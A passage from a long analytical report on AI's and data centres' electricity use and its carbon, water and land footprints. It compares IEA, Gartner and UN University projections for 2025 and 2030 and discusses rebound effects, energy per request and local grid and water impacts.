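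TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025. If it did so and sold all of that capacity, AI systems could have been drawing 23 GW by the end of the year. The IEA's figure for 2025 implies that data centres drew an average of 55 GW, and 23 GW is about 42% of that. Data centres were probably drawing more than the average by December, so AI's share would have been below 42%. De Vries-Gao's later paper, in the journal Patterns, gives a share of almost half because it compares AI's demand at the end of 2025 with data centres' average for 2024, which was 47 GW.

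VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) describes the 23 GW as what AI could require "in 2025" and compares it with the United Kingdom's average electricity use. Readers could easily take this to mean that AI drew 23 GW all year, which would total about 200 TWh. If demand instead rose steadily from 9.4 to 23 GW over the year, it averaged about 16 GW and AI used about 142 TWh, or 29% of the IEA's figure for data centres.

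That is very near the 147 TWh that Gartner's table gives with proportional overhead. The match is partly coincidental, because de Vries-Gao's estimate for servers before overhead is higher (about 118 TWh, compared with Gartner's 95 TWh), but he adds much less overhead. Still, both estimates make it likely that AI's full use in 2025 was well above 93 TWh.

### AI's share of world electricity in 2030

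Gartner's June release gives no AI figure for 2030, but its trends allow a rough estimate. If conventional servers' electricity use keeps growing at 2.4% a year and infrastructure still takes about 35% of the 1,200 TWh total, AI-optimised servers would use about 570 TWh, or 870 TWh with a proportional share of infrastructure. The table compares this estimate with the published projections, using the IEA's world total of 33,600 TWh.

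| What the figure covers | Source | 2025 | 2030 | Share of world electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI workloads" | Aczel and colleagues | 93 TWh | 378 TWh | 1.1% |
| AI-optimised servers | Gartner, November 2025 | 93 TWh | 432 TWh | 1.3% |
| AI-focused data centres | IEA, April 2026 | about 155 TWh | 465 TWh | 1.4% |
| AI-optimised servers | Extrapolated from Gartner, June 2026 | 95 TWh | about 570 TWh | 1.7% |
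| AI-optimised servers with proportional overhead | Extrapolated from Gartner, June 2026 | 147 TWh | about 870 TWh | 2.6% |

The published projections put AI's share of the world's electricity in 2030 at 1.1 to 1.4%. The headlines that gave AI 3% were wrong about the UN University report. AI could come close to 3% in 2030, but only under one of the higher forecasts for data centres, such as Gartner's from June, and with the broader measure of AI's use.

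### Why nobody can measure AI's share

A data centre's electricity meter measures the whole building. Working out AI's share requires the operator's records of which machines ran which jobs, and a rule for dividing up the electricity used for cooling. Even those records may not be enough to identify AI's share, because cloud companies rent machines to customers who decide what to run, and a single web search can use both ordinary software and an AI model.

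Companies could publish an estimate, as Google's researchers did in 2022. Google has since stopped, and its 2024 environmental report called the distinction between AI and other work "not meaningful", according to de Vries-Gao. The boundary is blurred, but Google, Microsoft and Meta all name AI as a reason for their growing electricity use, which would be hard to do without some idea of how much it uses.

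In October 2025 de Vries-Gao looked for the latest environmental reports of 11 large buyers of AI equipment. None of the companies gave a figure for AI's electricity use. Only Apple, Google and Meta reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's. Together, those data centres used about 51 TWh, roughly 12% of the 2024 world total for data centres. Only Apple and Meta gave figures for individual sites. Microsoft, Oracle, Tesla, Baidu and Tencent published one figure for the whole company. Amazon published no electricity figure, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, did not publish environmental reports.

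Data centres account for 98% of Meta's electricity use and 96% of Google's, so each company's total is close to its data-centre use. At Apple, which also runs shops and offices, the share is 67%. These percentages don't show how much of the electricity is used for AI rather than other computing.

Some developers publish the energy they used to train particular models. Aczel and colleagues cite 21 gigawatt-hours for Meta's largest Llama 3 model and 2.5 gigawatt-hours for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to disclose training energy. But even complete training figures would leave out most of AI's energy use if inference accounts for 80 to 90% of it.

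The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically because its forecasts depend on efficiency, the number of users and the kinds of tasks they choose, all of which are changing quickly.

### The UN's request to AI companies

Guterres's AI Environmental Transparency Initiative of June 2026 is meant to fill this gap. He wants the big AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI's Environmental Impact* (2026). UN University called the announcement a launch, while St. John (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that Guterres had "proposed" it. The difference matters little in practice because a UN secretary-general cannot make companies publish anything.

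A company that did everything Guterres asked would need to know how much electricity its AI systems use, since most of their carbon footprint comes from that electricity. But it could publish the footprint without the electricity figure, or report on its data centres as a whole and say that AI was included. According to VU Amsterdam, De Vries-Gao wants more specific reporting, with figures for each data centre that clearly separate AI from other applications.

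Companies would also have to agree on what to include, and Aczel and colleagues recommend that standards bodies harmonise the methods. For example, on Gartner's figures for 2025, a company that included a proportional share of overhead would report about 55% more electricity for AI than one with identical servers that left it out.

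## Whether efficiency gains lower or raise total use

Aczel and colleagues argue that more efficient AI may still use more electricity in total. Better chips and software reduce the electricity each task needs, making it cheaper to run. Companies then build AI into more products, people use it more often, and some switch to tasks that need more electricity, such as making videos. If use grows faster than the electricity per task falls, total consumption rises.

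There is good evidence that electricity use per task is falling. Whether total use also falls depends on how much extra use the lower cost causes, which is much harder to tell. Aczel and colleagues mostly write that total use "may" or "can" rise, but in one passage they make the much stronger claim that efficiency is "normally associated with an increase in overall consumption".

### Partial rebound and the Jevons paradox

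The idea goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who studied coal in 1865. People assumed that burning fuel more economically would reduce consumption, and he replied that "the very contrary is the truth", as *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him. Economists now measure the rebound effect as the percentage of the expected energy saving that extra use cancels out, according to *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025):

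rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving × 100%

The expected saving is what the efficiency gain would save if people kept using the service as much as before. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million requests a month at 1 watt-hour each, using 100 megawatt-hours. New software halves the electricity per request, so the expected saving is 50 megawatt-hours. If the lower cost brings in another 40 million requests, the chatbot uses 70 megawatt-hours and the actual saving is 30. The rebound is the missing 20 megawatt-hours, or 40% of the expected saving, and total use still falls.

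If requests rise to 250 million instead, the chatbot uses 125 megawatt-hours, 25 more than before the improvement. The rebound is 150%. A rebound above 100% is the Jevons paradox, which economists also call backfire.

Aczel and colleagues use "rebound effect" and "Jevons paradox" almost interchangeably, although partial rebound is much easier to find than a rise in total use. In one simulation reviewed in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, a 5% efficiency gain in every sector led to a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run. A study of Spain put the long-run figure at 87%. Energy use fell in both, though by less than 5%. These are models of whole economies, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from AI.

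Some rebound also happens outside data centres. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes direct rebound, in which people use a more efficient AI system more, from indirect rebound, in which they spend the time or money they save on something else. For example, a household robot might free its owner to travel, and the travel would add to the world's energy use but hardly to the 945 TWh projected for data centres.

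### Growth that would have happened anyway

The electricity needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. This resembles the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total use. However, only the extra use caused by greater efficiency counts as rebound, and people also used more AI because the models had improved and more employers had adopted them.

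The size of the rebound therefore depends on how much use would have grown without the efficiency gain, which nobody can observe. The table shows three possibilities for a year in which electricity per task falls tenfold and total electricity rises from 100 to 150 units.

| Growth in use without the efficiency gain | Electricity without the gain | Electricity with the gain and no rebound | Rebound |
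|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 156% |
| 3 times | 300 | 30 | 44% |
| 15 times | 1,500 | 150 | 0% |

The middle row uses the growth in active users that the IEA says major AI providers reported over the past year. It is only an illustration, because cheap or free access attracted some of those users. Also, the tenfold efficiency gain applies to a fixed task, while many users moved on to tasks that use more energy. But a 50% rise in electricity use is consistent with anything from no rebound to a strong Jevons paradox.

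Business use of AI has also grown as prices have fallen, but some of that growth would have happened anyway. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number used rose to 5.5 times its earlier level. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, called rising AI spending "Jevons paradox in action". But Bain's analysts also pointed out that companies feel compelled to upgrade to newer models and now use AI for more complex tasks, which need more tokens.

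### What price studies show

No study has measured the rebound effect for AI's electricity use. The closest is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how strongly demand for tokens responds to price. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut raises use by about 1%.

If the price of a token falls in proportion to the electricity it uses, total electricity use rises only when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price and electricity per token raises token use by 41% and cuts total electricity use by 29%. At 1.11, token use rises by 116% and total electricity use by 8%. But a token's price also covers chips, staff and profit, so it can fall for reasons unrelated to electricity.

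Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of AI models. Several companies often sell the same open model there at different prices, so the researchers could compare sales without differences in model quality distorting the result. Their preferred estimate was 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

That estimate is just above the threshold for the Jevons paradox, but it overstates how much total demand responds to price. When a developer switches to a cheaper seller of the same model, that seller's sales rise even though total use stays the same. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore see little room for a Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, because companies may need years to work out how to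 use cheaper AI.

If an elasticity of 1.11 applied to Bain's figures, halving the price would have multiplied token use by about 2.2. Use rose 5.5 times, so other causes would account for a further factor of about 2.5. This split is rough because Bain's customers aren't the same as OpenRouter's, but it suggests that lower prices explain only part of the increase.

The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token barely changed during 2025 because they spent the savings on better models. This fits the "heavier use" step in Aczel and colleagues' argument, although some customers would presumably have upgraded anyway.

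*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, covering 100 trillion tokens, also found that overall demand responded weakly to price. But it found signs of the Jevons paradox among very cheap models, which developers built into many more products. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity above 1 in a simulated market. It presents this as empirical support for the paradox, but the result shows only what would happen if customers behaved as the model assumes.

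### Electricity per request

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the electricity AI uses per task and records what each one includes. Only three AI developers in the collection had published figures per request, and Mistral's covered emissions and water instead of electricity.

Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. This figure includes the AI chips, the rest of the server, machines kept idle for busy periods, and overhead. Counting only the active chips gives 0.10 watt-hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain what that figure covered.

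Two modelling studies came close to those figures. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Microsoft employees, estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large open models on busy servers. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated 0.42 watt-hours for a short prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure Aczel and colleagues use for ChatGPT. The often-quoted 3 watt-hours dates from 2023, and Oviedo and colleagues consider it outdated because it doesn't account for companies processing many requests together.

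Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, use more electricity per query. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a typical long reasoning query uses 3.9 watt-hours. Jegham and colleagues found that long prompts to OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 used more than 33 watt-hours each.

The heaviest text-based use comes from coding agents, programs in which an AI model writes and tests software over many steps, usually rereading much of the earlier work at each one. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated the electricity used by his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by scaling up estimates for ordinary queries using his token records. The result was about 1,300 watt-hours a day, as Hunner (2026) reports. According to Willison (2026), that equals about 4,400 typical queries, or one run of a dishwasher.

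The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather kept a similar log of 1,138 prompts to Claude Code over eight weeks in 2026. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he estimates that the prompts used 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours in total, or roughly 60 to 290 watt-hours each. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how much electricity a model needs to reread text it has already processed.

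*Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki, 2026) reports much lower figures, from 2.3 to 42 watt-hours per task, for three models given real programming problems. These figures are minimums because they count only the tokens the models wrote. More than 99% of the tokens were text the models read, though reading a token takes far less electricity than writing one.

| Request | Electricity | What the figure includes | Source |
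|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Whole server, idle machines, overhead | Google, in Bahi |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not stated | OpenAI, in Bahi |
| Typical text query, large open model | 0.31 Wh | Whole server, overhead | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Long reasoning query | 3.9 Wh | Whole server, overhead | Oviedo and colleagues |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | Whole server, overhead | Bahi |
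| One short video | 124 Wh | Whole server, overhead | Bahi |
| Programming task by an agent | 2.3 to 42 Wh | Written tokens only | Ruf and colleagues |
| Prompt to a coding agent | 60 to 290 Wh | All tokens, at estimated rates | Skeptical Science |

Only Google's figure measures a commercial service in use. The image and video figures come from open models, and estimates for a short video range from 4 to 944 watt-hours. The agent figures are the weakest because they depend on two people's habits and on rates that no company has confirmed. *WFDB-x* (2026), which describes software written largely by AI agents, notes that Anthropic does not publish its models' energy use per token.

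The IEA says that video, reasoning and agents can use "hundreds or thousands of times" more electricity than simple text, which is about right for video and agents. A video uses about 360 times as much as a 0.34 watt-hour chat answer, and a prompt to an agent uses about 180 to 850 times as much. An ordinary reasoning answer uses closer to ten times as much.

A small share of heavy requests can cancel a large efficiency gain. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use about 0.7 gigawatt-hours. If a tenth of them were long reasoning queries, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. A fairly cautious set of efficiency improvements would cut that roughly in half, to 0.8, which is still slightly more than the original total for the same number of queries.

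### ChatGPT and the rest of AI's electricity

Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT uses 383 gigawatt-hours a year, about 0.4% of their 93 TWh for AI. The ChatGPT estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that every prompt takes the 0.42 watt-hours of a short one, while a few very long answers raise the average. Oviedo and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 gigawatt-hours for a billion queries allows for long answers and spare capacity. At that rate, ChatGPT would use about 0.67 TWh a year. If a tenth of its prompts needed long reasoning, it would use around 1.6 TWh, which is still less than 2% of the 93 TWh.

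Aczel and colleagues also estimate other uses, which account for some of the gap. They assume the volumes for images and video, and their video figure is for the "near future". Their search figure is for a scenario in which every web search produces an AI answer.

| Use | Assumed volume | Electricity each | Total per year | Share of 93 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT text prompts | 2.5 billion a day | 0.42 Wh | 0.38 TWh | 0.4% |
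| Images | 300 million a day | 2.9 Wh | 0.32 TWh | 0.3% |
| Videos | 25 million a day | 90 Wh, or 415 Wh for a fifth of them | 1.4 TWh | 1.5% |
| AI answers to all web searches | 5 trillion a year | 3 Wh | 15 TWh | 16% |
| Training | | | 9 to 19 TWh | 10 to 20% |

The training row follows from the estimate that running models takes 80 to 90% of AI's energy. The rows add up to at most 36 TWh, which leaves at least 57 TWh unexplained.

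The search figure is also much too high. The IEA estimates that replacing all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. At 5 trillion searches a year, that is under 0.8 watt-hours each, while Aczel and colleagues assume 3. Their report cites recent estimates of 0.05 to 0.3 watt-hours for standard AI queries, which would put the total at 1.5 TWh or less.

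Coding agents are unlikely to account for the gap in 2025. If 10 million programmers had each used 2,150 watt-hours a day, Bahi's figure for a full day of heavy use, on 250 working days, the total would have been 5.4 TWh. OpenRouter handled 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Even if models had written all of them, they would have taken less than 0.2 TWh at Couch's rate of 1,950 watt-hours per million written tokens. The price studies therefore cover only a tiny part of AI's electricity use.

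Most of the remainder probably goes to uses that the public rarely sees or doesn't think of as AI. Recommendation systems choose videos, products and advertisements for billions of people every day. Companies run AI on their own documents and customer records, and developers run experiments that never become products. Some chips also draw power while idle. The 93 TWh figure could be wrong, but de Vries-Gao's estimate from chip production was close to Gartner's figures, so a large error seems less likely than a large amount of unseen use.

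### The advice to users

Aczel and colleagues advise people to keep prompts and answers short, use conventional search for simple facts, choose smaller models, and generate images and videos at lower quality. Based on the figures above, some of this advice matters far more than the rest.

Shorter answers save little electricity. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a "concise mode" for ChatGPT could cut the electricity per prompt by a quarter and save 87 to 98 gigawatt-hours a year, about 0.1% of the total they estimate for AI. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day would save about 2 watt-hours daily. One prompt to a coding agent uses 150 watt-hours by Bahi's central estimate, more than that person would save in two months.

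The advice on search has weak support. The usual figure for a conventional search, 0.3 watt-hours, comes from a 2009 Google statement, and Oviedo and colleagues think it is probably too high for today's searches. An AI answer, at about 0.3 watt-hours, may therefore use more than a modern search, but only by a fraction of a watt-hour. Nobody has published a recent figure for conventional search.

The advice on video is much more useful. According to Aczel and colleagues, halving the number of frames cuts a video's electricity use by about 75%. For one of their heavier clips, which uses 415 watt-hours, that saves as much electricity as 740 ChatGPT prompts use. Images matter less than their report suggests. An image uses about seven times as much electricity as a ChatGPT prompt, based on their own figure for a prompt. The report describes an image as 60 times as demanding as a "short text answer"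 because it uses a very small language model for the comparison.

Choosing a smaller model saves electricity as long as the model can do the job. In the programming test by Ruf and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini used about a thirteenth as much electricity per task as the larger GPT-5.3-codex, but it solved 25% of the problems while GPT-5.3-codex solved 81%. Per solved problem, it used about a quarter as much. On maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini used 77% less electricity than GPT-4.1 but got far fewer right. After two further rounds of checking its own work, it was almost as accurate as GPT-4.1 and used 36% less electricity. After five rounds in total, it used more than GPT-4.1.

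Aczel and colleagues also recommend that organisations set budgets in tokens, chip-hours or kilowatt-hours, so that growing use doesn't cancel the savings. A token budget is easy to check but limits electricity use only loosely. By the estimates Ruf and colleagues used, a token from Claude Opus 4.6 takes about 14 times as much electricity as one from GPT-4.1-mini, so a team could switch models and use far more electricity without exceeding its token budget. A budget in kilowatt-hours would prevent that, but customers can't enforce one until AI companies tell them how much electricity their requests use.

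### What rebound means for 2030

Adding a rebound effect to the IEA's 945 TWh would count the same demand twice. The Base Case already assumes that efficiency keeps improving, and it starts from the number of servers that companies are expected to buy. Companies order servers based on how much work they expect, including the extra work that cheaper AI will attract. For the same reason, a tenfold efficiency gain per task would not justify dividing the 945 TWh by ten. A busy server draws about the same power however many requests it answers.

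The IEA gives no separate figure for rebound, so readers can't work out how much of the 945 TWh depends on it. If cheaper AI attracts more use than buyers now expect, they will order more servers, and consumption could move towards Gartner's 1,200 TWh. If it attracts less, they will order fewer. The High Efficiency Case holds demand for digital services at the Base Case level, so its saving of 77 TWh includes no rebound. A 50% rebound would halve the saving.

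The shortage of AI chips also limits rebound in the next few years. While demand exceeds supply, an operator that needs half as many chips for its current customers can use the rest to serve new ones. Electricity use then stays about the same, a rebound of close to 100%. Total use would rise above its earlier level only if operators installed more chips than they otherwise would have, which will be easier once memory production catches up.

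Efficiency gains could also slow until they no longer offset growth in demand. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that electricity use will follow demand more closely as hardware and buildings approach their physical limits. Consumption would then rise even without a rebound effect.

Agents could have a particularly large effect on total use. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each sent 20 short prompts and delegated ten tasks to an agent every day, they would use 550 TWh a year at current efficiency, more than the 378 TWh that Aczel and colleagues project for all AI in 2030. A tenfold improvement in efficiency would cut that to 55 TWh if usage stayed the same.

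## What a world share shows about local grids, carbon and water

A world share of almost 3% hides large local differences. Worldwide, factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning will each add more to electricity demand by 2030 than data centres will, but in Ireland data centres already take about a fifth of the supply. The percentage also does not show how much carbon, water or land goes with the electricity, because that depends on the power stations that generate it.

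### Data centres beside factories, cars and air conditioning

The IEA projects that industry will add more than three and a half times as much electricity demand as data centres between 2024 and 2030, according to *Five charts that put data-centre energy use – and emissions – into context* (Gabbatiss, 2025), published by the climate news site Carbon Brief. The IEA attributes 8% of the growth to data centres, and the other percentages in the table are approximations based on that figure.

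| | Added demand, 2024 to 2030 | Share of world growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1,936 TWh | about 30% |
| Electric vehicles | 838 TWh | about 13% |
| Air conditioning | 651 TWh | about 10% |
| Data centres | 530 TWh | 8% |

Data centres' share of the growth in world electricity use is nearly three times their share of total use, because their consumption rises more than four times as fast as that of all other users. Based on the UN University report's figures, AI alone would account for about 5% of that growth between 2025 and 2030.

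The order in the table also depends on which forecast is used. Gartner forecast in June that data centres would add about 150 TWh a year until 2030, slightly more than the 140 TWh a year the IEA expects from electric vehicles.

Niusha Shafiabady, who heads information technology at the Australian Catholic University, accepts the UN University findings but says AI "is not the largest environmental threat we face". She ranks fossil fuel emissions, land degradation and industrial agriculture above it, as Milton reports in *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*. The ranking is fair, but the threats overlap because fossil fuels generate nearly 60% of data centres' electricity. Her colleague Walayat Hussain objects to blaming AI for the whole footprint of digital infrastructure, yet the article later describes all 945 TWh as "AI-related".

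Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, calculated for the Science Media Centre that AI's own share, 374 TWh a year, would need about 45 GW of generating capacity, or 15% of the solar capacity China installed in 2025. This comparison understates the solar capacity needed, because the 45 GW would have to run almost all the time, while solar panels average only about 15% of their maximum output over a year. Supplying 374 TWh from solar would take about 285 GW of panels, nearly as much as China installed that year.

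### Ireland, the United States and Japan

Data centres cluster in a few places, whereas electric cars charge wherever their owners live. According to the IEA, a large AI site can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 households, and the biggest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. In the IEA's Base Case, the United States and China account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030. In that year, data centres would use over 1,200 kilowatt-hours per resident in the US, compared with slightly less than 2 per person in Africa.

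Aczel and colleagues write that data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015 and more than all the country's urban households. EirGrid, the national grid operator, has paused approvals of new connections around Dublin until 2028. Gabbatiss cites an IEA estimate that data centres' share in Ireland could reach 32% by 2026. That looks high, because the share would have to rise by almost four percentage points a year, compared with two a year between 2015 and 2023. However, sites that had connections before the pause can still add servers. Gabbatiss also cites an analysis by the Oeko-Institute, a German research organisation, that puts the share in the city of Dublin at 79%. EirGrid would face much the same problem whether the world share in 2030 was 2% or 4%.

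The IEA forecasts that US electricity demand will grow by more than 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030, with data centres accounting for about half of the increase. Total demand would rise by close to 2% a year, more than twice the rate of the past decade. Data centres would use roughly 9% of the country's electricity in 2030, three times the world share. In Virginia, their share had already reached 26%, according to the Oeko-Institute.

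A large share of growth can still be a small amount of electricity. Data centres account for more than half of the growth in Japan's electricity demand to 2030, a higher proportion than in the United States, yet they add only about 15 TWh. The proportion is high because Japan's other electricity demand is growing little. In Malaysia, where other demand is also rising quickly, data centres account for at most a fifth of the growth.

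Whether a cluster of data centres raises its neighbours' bills depends on the local grid. The IEA explains that where supply is tight, new demand forces companies to build power stations and lines, and prices may rise to pay for them. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large customer with steady demand can lower prices by spreading the fixed costs over more electricity. The main danger is that a utility builds for the load a developer requested, but the servers arrive late or never. Other customers may then pay for equipment that nobody needs, unless regulators make the developer cover the cost.

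### How the authors calculated carbon, water and land

The footprint intensities that Aczel and colleagues used, for carbon, water and land per kilowatt-hour, are world averages. They are the same for 2025 and 2030, as dividing the totals by the electricity shows:

945 billion kWh × 422 grams = 399 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent

945 billion kWh × 9.9 litres = 9.3 trillion litres of water

945 billion kWh × 153 square centimetres = 14,500 square kilometres of land

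| | 2025, all data centres | 2030, all data centres | 2030, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh | 378 TWh |
| Carbon | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes | 158 million tonnes |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres | 3.7 trillion litres |
| Land | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² | 5,744 km² |

This calculation's only input specific to data centres is their electricity use. Applying the same carbon, water and land intensities to the extra air conditioning expected by 2030 would give a footprint of about 275 million tonnes of carbon, 6.4 trillion litres of water and 10,000 square kilometres of land. If data centres used Gartner's figure of 1,200 TWh, all three of their footprints would be 27% larger.

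In Science Media Centre Spain's *A UN report details the increasingly serious consequences of AI*, Alfonso Valencia, who directs life sciences at the Barcelona supercomputing centre, warned that the projections rest on critical assumptions and that readers should not treat them as "absolute truths". Those assumptions include the intensities, and Madani co-authored all six studies that the report cites for them. Researchers often build on their own work, but this makes it more useful to compare the intensities with other people's estimates.

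A world average also doesn't account for where data centres are. This matters little for carbon, because the two largest hosts' differences from the average nearly cancel out. Aczel and colleagues put the carbon intensity of US electricity 18% below the world average and mainland China's 21% above it. Weighted by the IEA's projections for data centres in 2030, their combined carbon intensity is about 3% below the world average.

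The water estimate depends a great deal on which grids supply the electricity. The United States accounts for 45% of the 945 TWh, and Aczel and colleagues place it in a group of grids whose water footprint per kilowatt-hour is 43 to 66% below the world average. Applying that range to the US share, and the world average to the rest, reduces the total from 9.3 trillion litres to between 6.5 and 7.5 trillion. US electricity also uses only a fraction of the average amount of land, so the land estimate of 14,500 square kilometres is probably too high as well.

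### The IEA's lower carbon figure

The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* projects that generating data centres' electricity will emit about 320 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, a fifth less than the 399 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in the UN University report. The UN University figure includes methane and other greenhouse gases, while the IEA counts only carbon dioxide and leaves out data centres' backup generators. The IEA also uses the fuel mix of the grids that supply the data centres, and it expects that mix to change.

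The change in the electricity mix seems to explain nearly all of the gap. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes in 2024, or 434 grams per kilowatt-hour used. That is close to the 422 grams in the UN University report, despite the different scope. The IEA's figures imply 339 grams in 2030, 22% less than in 2024. The same reduction would cut the 399 million tonnes to about 310 million.

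The IEA has since become less optimistic about the years after 2030. In 2025 it expected emissions to fall to about 300 million tonnes by 2035, but in its April 2026 update it expects them to reach about 350 million. Its electricity projection for 2035 barely changed, so it must now expect dirtier power. Gas plants that developers are building at their own sites may be part of the reason.

In 2030, data centres would produce about 1% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, a smaller share than their 3% of electricity, because vehicles, boilers and furnaces burn so much fuel directly. Data centres are one of the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions the IEA expects to rise until 2030.

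Madani argues that buying renewable power does not solve the problem. He told the Associated Press that when a data centre takes clean electricity, less remains for other customers, who then use dirtier power (Borenstein, *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, 2026). This is true while the supply of clean power is fixed, but less so when a technology company's contract pays for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built. In the IEA's projection, renewables meet nearly half of data centres' additional demand to 2030, and gas and coal meet over 40%.

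AI could also reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by finding methane leaks or running heating systems better. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what data centres would emit in its Base Case. But it finds no momentum towards this, and says the effect could be marginal.

### Water for power stations and water for cooling

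The 9.3 trillion litres covers water associated with generating electricity, including losses from hydropower reservoirs and at power stations. It excludes the water data centres use to cool their own servers. Aczel and colleagues list direct cooling among the impacts they did not quantify, as Borenstein reported on the day of publication.

Turnbull-McRae's article for Live Science nevertheless says that AI will deplete more water "for cooling" than the world's population needs to drink. The New Zealand Science Media Centre's briefing contains the same mistake. Data centres use an average of about 1.8 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour of computing, and the best large sites use only 0.19, according to Pinheiro Privette in *AI and Water*. Data centres' computing equipment would use 732 TWh in 2030, so cooling would take 9.3 trillion litres only if they used about 12.7 litres per kilowatt-hour,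 seven times the average.

Comparisons with people's water needs also require care, because two correct calculations can make the same volume sound very different. The 9.3 trillion litres would meet the basic domestic needs of Sub-Saharan Africa's 1.3 billion people for a year, at a minimum of 20 litres each a day. It would also give everyone on Earth 2 litres of drinking water a day for about 1.6 years.

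The IEA's estimate of water consumption is much lower. According to Pinheiro Privette, it is about 560 billion litres a year for data centres now and 1.2 trillion in 2030. About two-thirds comes from electricity supply, a quarter from cooling and 8% from making chips. The off-site share agrees with a Bank of America estimate of about 75%, reported in Axios' *Sobering numbers on data centers' resource needs* (2026). If electricity keeps its two-thirds share, it would account for about 0.8 trillion litres in 2030, less than a tenth of the UN University figure.

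Such a large gap must come mainly from what each estimate includes. Reservoirs and crops grown for fuel need far more water per kilowatt-hour than coal or gas plants do, and the IEA probably leaves out most of that water. The IEA also estimates that data centres already account for over 9 trillion litres of water withdrawals a year, which is easily confused with the 9.3 trillion. Withdrawal means all the water taken from a river or aquifer, even if a power station returns most of it, while consumption means only the water that isn't returned, for example because it evaporates.

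Thomas Scrimgeour of the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, published the most detailed criticism of the water figure. In *Is the AI water panic real?* (Scrimgeour, 2026), he argues that water flows away unharmed after turning a hydropower dam's turbine, so counting both the electricity and the water is double-counting. However, the UN University's world average of 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour is too low to include that flow, so it must count mainly evaporation. A litre of water falling 100 metres releases 981 joules, so generating one kilowatt-hour takes nearly 3,700 litres. Hydropower supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity, so including the flow would raise the world average to hundreds of litres per kilowatt-hour.

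Scrimgeour is right, though, that using less electricity would not necessarily save the water. An existing reservoir loses about as much to evaporation whether or not a data centre uses its power. Cutting demand would reduce evaporation only if it kept someone from building another dam.

His best argument is that water in one place cannot replace water in another. An extra litre in a Swedish reservoir does nothing for a household in Sub-Saharan Africa that walks to a well. But he misquotes the figure he is criticising, pairing AI's 3.7 trillion litres with the needs of 1.3 billion people. The 1.3 billion corresponds to the 9.3 trillion litres for all data centres, and AI's share would meet the needs of just over 500 million people.

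Amounts of water that are tiny on a world scale can cause local shortages. In 2021 Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, withdrew about 1.3 billion litres, according to Pinheiro Privette. That was 29% of the city's water demand, but about one seven-thousandth of 9.3 trillion litres. Google has committed $28.5 million to improving the city's water system. In the Netherlands, a Microsoft site used 84 million litres during the drought of 2021, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million, and local farmers have opposed its water use since. Helen Rutter, a hydrogeologist at the New Zealand research company Lincoln Agritech, told the Science Media Centre that comparisons with whole populations give a sense of scale but do not show local effects, which planners have to assess site by site.

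### The case for counting water and land

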